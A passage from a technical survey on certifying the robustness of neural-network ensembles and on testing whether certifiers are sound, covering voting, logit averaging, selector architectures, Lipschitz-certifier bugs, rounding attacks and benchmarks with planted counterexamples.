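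Together, the queries would give both a lower and an upper bound on the false-certificate rate for the inputs tested, while CasA gives only a lower bound. The computation they need depends on the size of the cascade. For a cascade of three small MNIST networks, such as the one at radius 0.3, the second query needs two copies of each earlier network and one of the last. Each network has 4,804 hidden units, so the query has about 24,000. Tjeng and colleagues report results for the large MNIST networks of Wong and colleagues, which are slightly larger, with 28,064 hidden units each. The cascade query may still take longer than expected from its size, because the second points can lie up to 2ε from x, and a larger region leaves more units undecided.

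## Combination rules that keep certificates valid, and what they cost

A cascade's certificates fail because the certificate bits determine which model answers, and those bits can change inside the ball. A vote can avoid this by predicting from the labels alone and using the bits only to decide whether to issue a certificate. Mangal and colleagues propose replacing the cascade with a weighted vote of this kind and prove that it preserves soundness. But in their experiments, it never certified more inputs than the best single model.

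### Weighted voting

Each model gets a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. At an input x, let C(j) be the total weight of the models that certify the label j, and let U be the total weight of the models that certify nothing. The ensemble predicts the label y with the largest total weight, counting certified and uncertified votes alike. It issues a certificate if

C(y) > U + C(j) for every other label j.

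To see why this is sound, take any x′ within ε of x. Every model that certifies y at x also outputs y at x′, so y has at least C(y) votes there. A rival j can receive votes at x′ only from the C(j) models that certified j at x and the U models that certified nothing, so it gets at most C(j) + U votes. This is less than C(y), so y wins at x′ too. The certificate bits at x′ don't matter here because they don't affect the predicted label. Like the lemma on accepting models, the proof assumes sound certifiers.

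Suppose three models with equal weights return (3, 1), (3, 1) and (8, 0) on a handwritten digit. Then C(3) is 2/3, U is 1/3, and no model certifies another label, so the ensemble certifies 3. If the models instead return (3, 0), (5, 1) and (3, 1), a cascade returns a certified 5. The vote predicts 3, but C(3) is only 1/3 and U + C(5) is 2/3. The ensemble returns no certificate because the first model might switch to 5 somewhere in the ball. Three models that all output 3 also get no certificate if only one of them certifies it, because the other two might switch.

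Apart from ties, no sound query-access certificate for this vote can cover more inputs. If C(y) is less than U + C(j) for some rival j, the labels and bits at x don't rule out a neighbouring input where every uncertified model outputs j and j wins.

When the certifiers report radii, the vote also has a certified radius. If three equally weighted models agree on a label and certify it to radii of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the vote is certified to 0.7, the largest radius that two of them reach. Voting also takes more computation than a cascade, which can stop at the first model that accepts.

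Mangal and colleagues restate equal voting in an appendix as a search over orderings of the models. As printed, that definition requires one more agreeing model than a majority, so in an ensemble of three, all three would have to agree. The definition is still sound, but a tester who implements it will measure a lower CRA than the inequality above gives.

### How far voting can raise certified accuracy

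Mangal and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that voting can help. Three equally weighted models each certify the correct label on 50 of 100 test inputs, in this pattern:

| Test inputs | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Certified | No | Certified |
| 26–50 | Certified | Certified | No |
| 51–75 | No | Certified | Certified |
| 76–100 | No | No | No |

Each of the first 75 inputs has two certified votes for the correct label, so the ensemble's CRA is 75%.

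Three equal voters with these CRAs cannot do better, because one certified vote is never enough. If only one model certifies the correct label, each of the other two certifies either a rival or nothing. U + C(j) is then at least 1/3 for some rival j, and the single vote, worth 1/3, does not exceed it. Every input that counts towards the ensemble's CRA therefore needs at least two correct certificates. The three models have 150 between them, enough for at most 75 inputs. In general, the CRA of three equal voters is at most half the sum of their separate CRAs.

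Adding models raises the limit on an ensemble's CRA slowly. If no model ever certifies a wrong label, an ensemble of N models with equal votes, where N is odd, needs (N + 1)/2 correct certificates to certify an input correctly. Its CRA is therefore at most 2N/(N + 1) times the average CRA of its models. This is 1.5 times the average for three models, 1.67 times for five, and always less than double.

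Beating the best model is a separate requirement. Compared with its best member, a vote of three gains the inputs that both other models certify correctly and the best one does not, and loses the inputs that only the best one certifies correctly. In the thought experiment, the vote gains 25 inputs and loses none, because no input has exactly one certificate. Trained models have to come close to this pattern for their vote to outperform the best one.

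### Equal votes among trained networks

Mangal and colleagues first applied equal voting to the networks from the 2018 cascades.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Models | Best single CRA | Equal-vote CRA | Equal-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small, exact | 6 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 61.68% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 7 | 94.94% | 9.29% | 65.85% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Large | 5 | 95.55% | 10.12% | 63.89% |
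| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 3 | 56.21% | 11.48% | 56.46% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Large | 3 | 58.02% | 26.95% | 65.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Small | 5 | 46.43% | 18.58% | 40.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Large | 4 | 52.65% | 18.07% | 48.92% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Small | 3 | 20.58% | 10.78% | 24.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Large | 3 | 16.04% | 5.18% | 21.01% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small, exact | 6 | 43.52% | 6.42% | 74.25% |
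| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small | 6 | 43.34% | 6.74% | 74.24% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Large | 6 | 43.96% | 6.35% | 65.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Small | 2 | 46.05% | 11.47% | 38.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Large | 6 | 50.26% | 10.56% | 39.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | ResNet | 4 | 51.65% | 22.74% | 46.71% |

In the first row, the vote certifies one image out of 10,000 with the correct label, while the best model alone certifies 9,554. Sequential training causes this by leaving the models with almost no overlap in what they certify. The row with two models shows the overlap directly, because two models with equal votes must both certify a label for the vote to certify it. The first model certifies 46.05% of the images correctly, but both models do so on only 11.47%.

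The first row is also evidence against the suggestion that the later models in these cascades are all nearly constant functions. Suppose all five later models returned fixed labels with certificates everywhere, and let d be the most common of these labels. Whenever the first model certified d on an image of that digit, its vote would put d ahead of every other label. The vote would then certify at least 4% of the test set correctly, rather than 0.01%. At least some of the later models must therefore behave differently, though the last one alone could still be constant.

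The networks that Mangal and colleagues trained independently, three per ensemble, overlap far more. In the table below, "learned" means the weights were fitted to data.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Best single CRA | Equal-vote CRA | Learned-weight CRA | Best single accuracy | Equal-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small, exact | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% | 99.02% | 99.16% |
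| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 94.46% | 94.94% | 98.79% | 98.78% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 55.24% | 56.21% | 85.23% | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% | 60.86% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Small | 21.04% | 20.44% | 21.04% | 28.29% | 28.32% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small, exact | 43.52% | 42.71% | 43.52% | 88.14% | 88.19% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small | 43.34% | 42.87% | 43.34% | 87.73% | 87.99% |
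| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Small | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% | 54.39% | 57.40% |

Equal voting has a lower CRA than the best single model in all eight rows, by 0.05 to 8.98 percentage points, although its ordinary accuracy is higher in six of them.

Mangal and colleagues attribute this to too much overlap and almost no diversity. Their cascade results for the same networks suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The models do differ in what they certify, but too often only one certifies the correct label, and the equal vote needs two. An input counts towards a cascade's claimed CRA only if at least one model certifies the correct label. For CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, the cascade's claimed CRA is 52.33% and the vote reaches 37.07%, so exactly one model certifies the correct label on at least 15% of the images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the share is at least 10%.

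The comparison may also be less fair to voting than it appears. In six of the eight rows, the best single model has the same CRA and accuracy, to two decimal places, as the best model in the corresponding 2018 cascade. One of the three networks is therefore probably the cascade's first model or an exact retraining of it. In two of the CIFAR-10 rows, this network is about four points better than the member with the largest learned weight. A vote among three equally strong networks might lose less.

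### Learned weights mostly select one model

To fit the weights, Mangal and colleagues define a voting margin for each training input with true label y:

m = C(y) − U − (the largest C(j) among the other labels).

The ensemble certifies the correct label when its margin m is positive. The count of positive margins has no useful gradient, so the method divides each negative margin by 100,000 and then maximises the average of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) instead.

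In all 23 learned ensembles, one model ended up with between 0.660 and 0.996 of the total weight. Because that is more than half, the weighted vote always returns that model's label and certifies an input exactly when that model does.

Mangal and colleagues write that this procedure ensures the ensemble performs at least as well as the best single model, but their tables contain four exceptions. For the small cascade-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the learned weights reach a CRA of 19.00%, compared with 20.58% for the best model. The other three, in the table above, fall short by 0.07, 4.08 and 3.93 points. In each case the procedure put most of the weight on a weaker model. Another entry must be a misprint, because the paper lists an accuracy of 61.68% next to a CRA of 95.54% for the first cascade-trained ensemble, and CRA can never exceed accuracy. The accuracy matches the equal-voting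 column and probably belongs there.

A flaw in the objective may contribute. Mangal and colleagues chose this curve partly because it flattens out, so that training would not favor large margins on a few inputs. But the weights add up to 1, so no margin exceeds 1, and the curve is almost straight over that range. The objective therefore rewards the size of the margins nearly as much as their number. In the thought experiment, equal weights give 75 inputs a margin of 1/3 and score about 0.562. Putting all the weight on one model gives 50 inputs a margin of 1 and has the highest score, about 0.616, even though it lowers CRA from 75% to 50%.

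For three models, learning better weights could hardly have changed the outcome. If every weight is below one half, any two models outvote the third, so the certificates are the same as under equal voting except where the three models certify three different labels. Unless such inputs are common, the best weighted vote is either the equal vote or the best single model. For the cascade-trained ensembles with four or more models, the best weights are still unknown. Instead of learning weights, a tester can use held-out data to measure the CRA of each model and of an equal vote over each subset of models.

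### Averaging the logits

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, give up query access. Their ensemble, RobBoost, averages the models' logits with fitted weights and certifies the average. For a predicted class, a rival and a change δ to the input, existing verification methods give a lower bound on each model's lead that is linear in δ:

lead of model t ≥ cₜ + Lₜ·δ for every δ of size at most ε.

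Here cₜ is a number and Lₜ a vector with one entry per pixel. With weights αₜ, the average lead is at least Σαₜcₜ + (ΣαₜLₜ)·δ. In the ℓ∞ norm the smallest value of this bound over the ball is

Σαₜcₜ − ε‖ΣαₜLₜ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If this is positive against every rival, no change in the ball alters the ensemble's prediction.

Averaging can certify inputs that voting cannot, because the models' opposite sensitivities cancel. Suppose an image has two pixels, which can change by δ₁ and δ₂, each at most ε = 1 in size. Suppose also that the leads of two models are at least 1.5 + δ₁ + δ₂ and 1.5 + δ₁ − δ₂. Each bound can fall to −0.5, so neither model certifies the input, and a vote cannot either. The average of the bounds is 1.5 + δ₁, which never falls below 0.5, so the averaged network is certified.

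The same example contradicts one step of the published method. Before fitting the weights, Zhang and colleagues discard the cases where every model's bound is negative, reasoning that the ensemble cannot improve them. Both bounds are negative in the example, yet the average is certified. The mistake may lead to worse weights, but it doesn't invalidate any certificate.

In the main experiment, they combined 12 networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, all trained with the dual-network method. Fitted weights gave a lower robust error than a plain average in all five settings, by 0.09 to 2.17 points. Their claim that the ensemble is better on all metrics than the best single network in the literature holds for the two comparisons they print, but not for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the ensemble's robust error is 49.51% and the single ResNet of Wong and colleagues had 46.11%. The ordinary and PGD errors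 for these ensembles are all multiples of 1/256, so they probably come from only 256 images, which would make an error of 35% uncertain by about six points either way.

A second experiment allows a comparison with the best member. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture, each on a different random 80% of the pixels.

| Dataset and radius | Robust error, best member | Robust error, plain average | Robust error, fitted weights |
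|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 42.98% | 43.94% | 42.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.73% | 53.61% | 53.61% |

The gain of 1.12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 shows that a valid deterministic certificate for an ensemble can cover more inputs than the best member's certificate. The gain on MNIST is 0.14 points, or 14 images if the test set has 10,000, and could be due to chance.

Training the networks in sequence helped more. Each new network was trained to improve the certified bound of the whole sum while the earlier ones stayed fixed. Robust error fell from 39.8% for the first network to 34.6% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 51.18% to 49.55% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Like the 2018 cascades, this procedure concentrates the training of later networks on inputs that earlier ones fail to certify, but its certificate covers the combined function that makes the predictions.

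These results are from 2019, and it is still unsettled how much newer deterministic ensembles gain over their best members. In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) develop a general certification theory based on a property they call S-Lipschitzness, but such a theory doesn't establish how much ensembles of trained networks gain. A tester judging a newer ensemble should ask for the CRA of every member, because beating a plain average or an older network doesn't show that the ensemble beats its best member.

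### Certifying the choice of model

A cascade can also be made valid by guaranteeing that the same model answers throughout the ball. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) builds this guarantee into an architecture called ACE. ACE has a certification network trained for provable robustness, a more accurate core network without guarantees, and a selector that sends each input to one of them. The selector is either a separate network or a threshold on the entropy of the certification network's output, which is low when that network assigns most of the probability to one class.

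The ensemble issues a certificate when, across the whole ε-ball, the selector chooses the certification network and that network's label does not change. The final prediction is then the same everywhere in the ball. If the selector chooses the core network, the input usually gets no certificate. The page for the published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, recommends against trying to certify the core networks, because they lack provable training and are typically large.

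Without a certified core, the ensemble can certify only inputs that the certification network certifies, so its CRA is at most that network's. The benefit is higher ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mueller and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.1% and a CRA of 27.5%. The single ResNet of Wong and colleagues had an accuracy of about 68% and a CRA of about 54%.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, apply the design to ImageNet with randomized smoothing, using the smaller of the selector's and the certification network's radii. Raising the entropy threshold sends more inputs to the certification network:

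| Entropy threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (certification network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Certified accuracy never exceeds 42.2%, the certification network's accuracy on its own. Raising it further would require at least two certifiable networks with different strengths and a selector guaranteed to choose the right one.

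### Taking the largest of several certificates

Using the best certificate for each input is valid if all the certificates are for the same classifier. If one certifier proves that a model's label is constant within radius 0.5 and another proves it within 0.8, the label is constant within 0.8. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) does this for a single smoothed classifier, taking the largest of three radii computed from the same noisy samples. The extra computation is negligible because evaluating the network on the samples takes most of the time.

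All three radii follow from the same bounds on the class probabilities, so if those bounds hold, all three radii are valid. Trying several certifiers therefore does not require a stricter confidence level. If each certifier drew its own samples, they could fail separately, and picking the largest radius would require a correction.

On ImageNet with noise of standard deviation 1, the largest of the three radii exceeded 0.05 for 98% of the samples, compared with 89% for the formula of Cohen and colleagues alone. The median radius rose only from 1.57 to 1.59. However, Cullen and colleagues use the simplified version of that formula, which needs only the top class's probability and gives no certificate when the lower bound on that probability is below one half. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.2 on the probabilities of the top two classes, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.29. Cohen and colleagues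 proved that no valid certificate based only on those two bounds can be larger, so the other two certifiers could not improve on the full formula.

The maximum is no longer valid when the certificates belong to different classifiers, because the ensemble switches to whichever model has the largest radius. On the number line, F₁ turns from red to blue at −0.5 and F₂ at 2, and each radius is the distance to that model's boundary. At t = 0.7, F₂ has the larger radius, so the ensemble returns red with a radius of 1.3. At t = 0.8, F₁ has the larger radius, so the ensemble returns blue, also with a radius of 1.3. Both certificates are false, because the points are 0.1 apart and have different labels.

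A valid radius for this rule has to account for the switch. If neither model's radius can change by more than the distance the input moves, the order of the two radii stays the same for any move shorter than half their difference, so the ensemble can certify that distance when the models disagree. At t = 0.7 the radii are 1.3 and 1.2, so the valid radius is 0.05, exactly the distance to the point where the ensemble's label changes.

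## Testing the certifiers of the individual models

The soundness proof for weighted voting and the lemma on accepting models both assume that every constituent certifier is sound. If a certifier issues a false certificate, even a valid combination rule can pass it on, and a tester who finds the violation may wrongly blame the rule. A certifier with a correct proof can still be unsound as a program. Its code may contain a bug or an approximation that errs in the wrong direction, and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact.

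### Flaws in the code for globally robust networks

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues released with their Lipschitz certifier. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The first flaw affects the Lipschitz constants. To estimate the spectral norm of a layer with weight matrix M, the code uses power iteration. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM and rescales the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it divides by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. If the weights are so small that this length is well below 10⁻⁹, each iteration shrinks the vector and the estimated norm comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate is 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

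To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without robust training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The true Lipschitz constants stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimates became very small. The code reported a CRA of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test points. At most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can therefore be robust at that radius. The 8,682 images are 86.8% of the test set, which is less than the certified share, although the tutorial by Brau and colleagues says it was greater.

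This attack requires control of the model's initial weights, and it can work even if the victim then applies robust training. An adversary could, for example, publish a model online and claim that it is robust. Anyone who builds an ensemble from downloaded models is exposed to this attack.

To exploit the second flaw, an attacker must control the input and know the weights. When computing the extra output that marks a prediction as uncertified, the code should exclude only the predicted class from the list of rivals, but it excludes every class whose logit equals the highest one. If all logits are equal, no rivals remain and the code certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

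Exploiting the third flaw also requires control of the weights. If the weights are close to the smallest numbers that the computer can represent, the computed Lipschitz constants round to zero, and the code certifies every output at every radius.

Two simple tests would have revealed the first two flaws. For the first, a tester can halve all the weights and biases of one hidden layer in a ReLU network and double the weights of the next layer. The network's outputs stay the same, and so should a Lipschitz constant computed from the layers' norms. If the constant falls as the tester repeats this, the code is probably underestimating it. For the second flaw, the tester can pass a vector of equal logits directly to the certification routine. Ordinary test images would probably not reveal this bug because exact ties are rare.

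### Bounding a Lipschitz constant from above

Power iteration underestimates the spectral norm even without the bug. The norm is the most that M can stretch any vector, so ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ can't exceed it for any v. More steps raise the estimate toward the norm, but if the starting vector is at right angles to the direction that M stretches most, exact power iteration never finds that direction.

Because the certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, underestimating the constant makes the radius too large. The errors multiply across layers, so if the estimated norm of each of ten layers is 1% too low, the radius is 10.6% too large.

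Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After n steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the square root of this value n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by a factor of 2 and leaves the other unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. In this example, power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

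| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Tobler and colleagues built a certifier based on Gram iteration and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable, it cuts off matrix entries after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with a method that always gives an upper bound.

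The table compares its CRA with that of the original code on the same robustly trained networks.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | CRA, verified certifier | Shortfall from the original code | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.01 points | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points | 19 hours |

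The original code therefore probably gave nearly correct results on these networks and failed badly only on manipulated weights. The program computes the constants once per network, and each certificate then takes about 8 milliseconds. It supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes that the network itself calculates with exact real numbers.

### How rounding makes a certified radius too large

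Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed how an attacker can exploit rounding. Their simplest target is a two-class linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its exact certified radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the decision boundary. A computer rounds after each operation, so the computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. An adversarial input may then lie at a distance between the two.

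Ordinary PGD takes steps that are too coarse to find such inputs, so the attack works as follows.

1. Find the direction that leads most directly to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier this is the direction of w or its opposite. A ReLU network is linear in a small region around each input, so the attacker takes small steps and recalculates the direction after each one.
2. Move from x in this direction by exactly the computed radius.
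3. Try thousands of tiny variations of this change. In each variation, every component either stays the same or moves to one of the two nearest representable numbers above or below it.
4. Keep any variation that changes the label and whose norm is no larger than the computed radius.

In one case the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A change of size 333.6087764918924 turned a certified "1" into a "0".

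The computed norm of the change also has a rounding error. In Jin and colleagues' weak threat model, only the computed norm must be within the certified radius. In their strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true norm must also be within that radius. Only a successful attack in the strong model proves that the certificate is false in the exact norm.

| Target | Success rate, weak model | Success rate, strong model |
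|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, high dimension | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer verifier | 15.83% | Not tested |
| The same with only positive hidden weights and biases | 60.76% | Not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding raises the computed radius about as often as it lowers it. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues found an adversarial example, then ran the verifier at exactly the radius where they had found it. These rates therefore describe inputs at the edge of the certified region. They don't show how many certificates are false at a radius fixed in advance.

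The attack also succeeded on up to 21.11% of the certificates from randomized smoothing. At the same noise level, the rate fell to 4.79% with 10,000 noise samples instead of 100, so much of that success may come from sampling error.

Jin and colleagues recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The certifier then reports the lower bound on the radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded in either threat model. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. They constructed linear classifiers where it reaches about 1,000.

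### Verifying the network that actually runs

Interval arithmetic corrects the certifier's radius calculation, but the network also rounds when it classifies an input. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the network's rounding could make the verified certifier issue false certificates, even though the certifier itself makes no rounding errors. Lipschitz constants usually overestimate a network's sensitivity, so the safety margin might have been large enough to cover the network's errors.

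It was not always large enough. Murray found false certificates for all three networks in the second-to-last table, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A second search, which used the standard radii and allowed only images with 8-bit pixel values, found no violations for these networks.

The result changed when the adversary could choose the biases. Murray added 10⁶ to the bias of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and gave the output layer biases that cancel this addition. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certificates stay the same. But the network runs in 32-bit floating point (float32), where neighbouring numbers near 10⁶ are about 0.06 apart. Adding and then subtracting the large value leaves rounding errors that can exceed the difference between two logits.

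Altering the network lowered its accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the network labels differently. With similar changes to the networks, the search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). A tester who checks only accuracy and Lipschitz constants would not notice the manipulation.

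Murray's own certifier adds two error terms to the Lipschitz test. For each rival class it requires

(computed lead at x) − Lε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0,

where L limits how fast the exact lead can change. E(x) bounds how far rounding can shift the lead at x, and E(ball) bounds the same shift at any other input in the ball. Both terms are necessary because the proof starts from a rounded lead at x and has to guarantee a rounded lead at x′, while the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network in between. The certifier rejects every certificate that Murray's counterexamples refuted. It costs little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. In the 16-bit format float16, the error terms grow too large for useful certificates.

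*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concluded more broadly that even a neural network verifier that allows for rounding may not cover every output the deployed network can produce. To its authors' knowledge, every existing verifier had this problem. The paper proposes no fix, but suggests that a verifier would have to follow the deployed system's exact sequence of operations and its rounding rules. Murray avoids part of this difficulty with an error bound that holds regardless of the order in which a layer's products are added. The theory still excludes some common networks, such as those with sigmoid activations.

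Low precision can also affect how the Lipschitz constant is obtained. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, a 2026 design that enforces the constant during training and uses reduced precision to save computation. Its guarantee then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the final certification step.

### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

A tester needs inputs that are known not to be robust but are hard to attack successfully. Most benchmarks don't supply them. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou claimed to verify every instance of one benchmark, and no other verifier could refute its claims. The organisers later found these claims unsound.

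Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, train small networks to have a known counterexample near each of a set of random inputs. For each input, they choose a random change in which every component is at least 98% of the ℓ∞ radius, and train the network to misclassify the changed input by a small margin. At the same time, they use adversarial training to make the network robust to changes that PGD finds. They keep only counterexamples that both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps miss. In two of the networks they examined, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

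The finished benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. It also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot just program a verifier to reject everything. Zhou and colleagues found false claims from three established verifiers. Depending on the settings, α,β-CROWN made 7 or 10 false claims and NeuralSAT made 4 or 10. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29.

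The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that an average-pooling layer always moves its window by the window's full width. When a layer moved its window by a different amount, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

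*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark version in which every instance has a counterexample, so if a tool claims to verify one, that probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) kept the benchmark and added a residual network.

A verifier can also pass by failing to certify anything, for example because it runs out of time, so a tester should check how many of the inputs without planted counterexamples the verifier certifies. Lipschitz certifiers are especially likely to pass this way, since their constants are usually far too large for networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. The rescaling and tied-logit tests are more informative for these certifiers.

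### How much error a vote can tolerate

A weighted vote can remain robust even if one of its certifiers is wrong. We derive this result here from the soundness proof for voting. Let m be the voting margin at x for the predicted label y, defined as the certified weight for y minus both the uncertified weight and the largest certified weight for a rival label. The ensemble issues a certificate when m is positive.

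Suppose that one model of weight w certifies y at x, but its certificate is false. At some x′ in the ball it may vote for a rival instead. The label y then loses w votes and the rival gains w, so the guaranteed lead of y falls by up to 2w. The ensemble's certificate is still true if

m > 2w.

If several models may be faulty, w is their combined weight. A faulty certificate for a rival label is less harmful than one for y. It can add w to a different rival but takes nothing from y, so it reduces the guaranteed lead by at most w. A model that certifies nothing at x doesn't affect this calculation, because the proof already assumes that it may vote for any label.

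With three equally weighted models, one fault can lower the margin by 2w, which is 2/3. If all three certify y, the margin is 1 and the certificate survives one fault. If only two certify y and the third certifies nothing, the margin is 1/3 and one fault can make the certificate false. A tester who suspects that one model is faulty but doesn't know which should use the largest weight as w.

For an odd number of equally weighted models, tolerating one fault requires one more certified vote than a bare majority. The stricter definition of equal voting in Mangal and colleagues' appendix therefore tolerates one fault, apparently by accident. Their learned weights do not protect against a fault in the heaviest model. That model always had more than half the total weight, so twice its weight (2w) exceeded 1, the largest possible margin.

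Unlike a vote, a cascade cannot tolerate even one faulty model, because that model alone can supply the label at x′. A vote's tolerance is less useful when models share code. The auto_LiRPA bug would have affected every constituent model with the same kind of pooling layer, and their combined weight could easily exceed half the margin.

### Finding the cause of a violation

Before attacking the ensemble, a tester should run the code tests above on each certifier and attack each model's certificates separately. If an attack on the ensemble then finds a certified input x and a violating input x′, the tester can separate the possible causes by checking them in the following order.

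1. **Check each model alone.** Run every model and certifier at both points. If a model certifies either point but labels the other differently, its certificate is false, since x and x′ are within ε of each other. This check requires no further search.
2. **Check the rule.** If every model is consistent with its own certificates, the fault lies in the combination. For a cascade, this is the failure that Mangal and colleagues proved possible. For a weighted vote, the proof rules it out, so the code that counts the votes must contain an error.
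3. **Check the arithmetic.** Recalculate the labels, the certificates and the distance in higher precision, with interval arithmetic where possible. If the labels now agree, rounding inside a network probably caused the violation. If a certificate disappears, the certifier's own rounding is the likely cause. If nothing changes, the tester should look for an error in the algorithm or the code.

The third step also applies when the first step has identified a faulty model, because that model's certificate may be correct in exact arithmetic and false only for the network as it runs. Such a violation still affects anyone who uses the deployed system.

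The existing results suggest that the rule is the main cause for the 2018 cascades. The independently trained MNIST cascades use the same certifier, and if it were badly faulty, the attack would probably have found far more violations there. Running the first check on the counterexamples from the sequentially trained cascades would test this directly.

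## Testing ensembles certified with random noise

A smoothed ensemble combines the models first and then certifies the result with the noise-based method of Cohen and colleagues, whereas cascades and weighted votes combine certificates already computed for each model. This avoids the cascade's fault because there is only one classifier to certify. But the certificates depend on random samples, so a tester has to allow for sampling error both at the certified input and at any input that seems to violate the certificate.

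### Building and certifying a smoothed ensemble

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the logits of k networks:

f̄(x) = (f₁(x) + … + fₖ(x)) / k.

Let F̄(x) be the class with the highest average logit. Smoothing F̄ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives the smoothed ensemble G. Unlike deterministic logit averaging, this method needs no bounds on the networks' internals.

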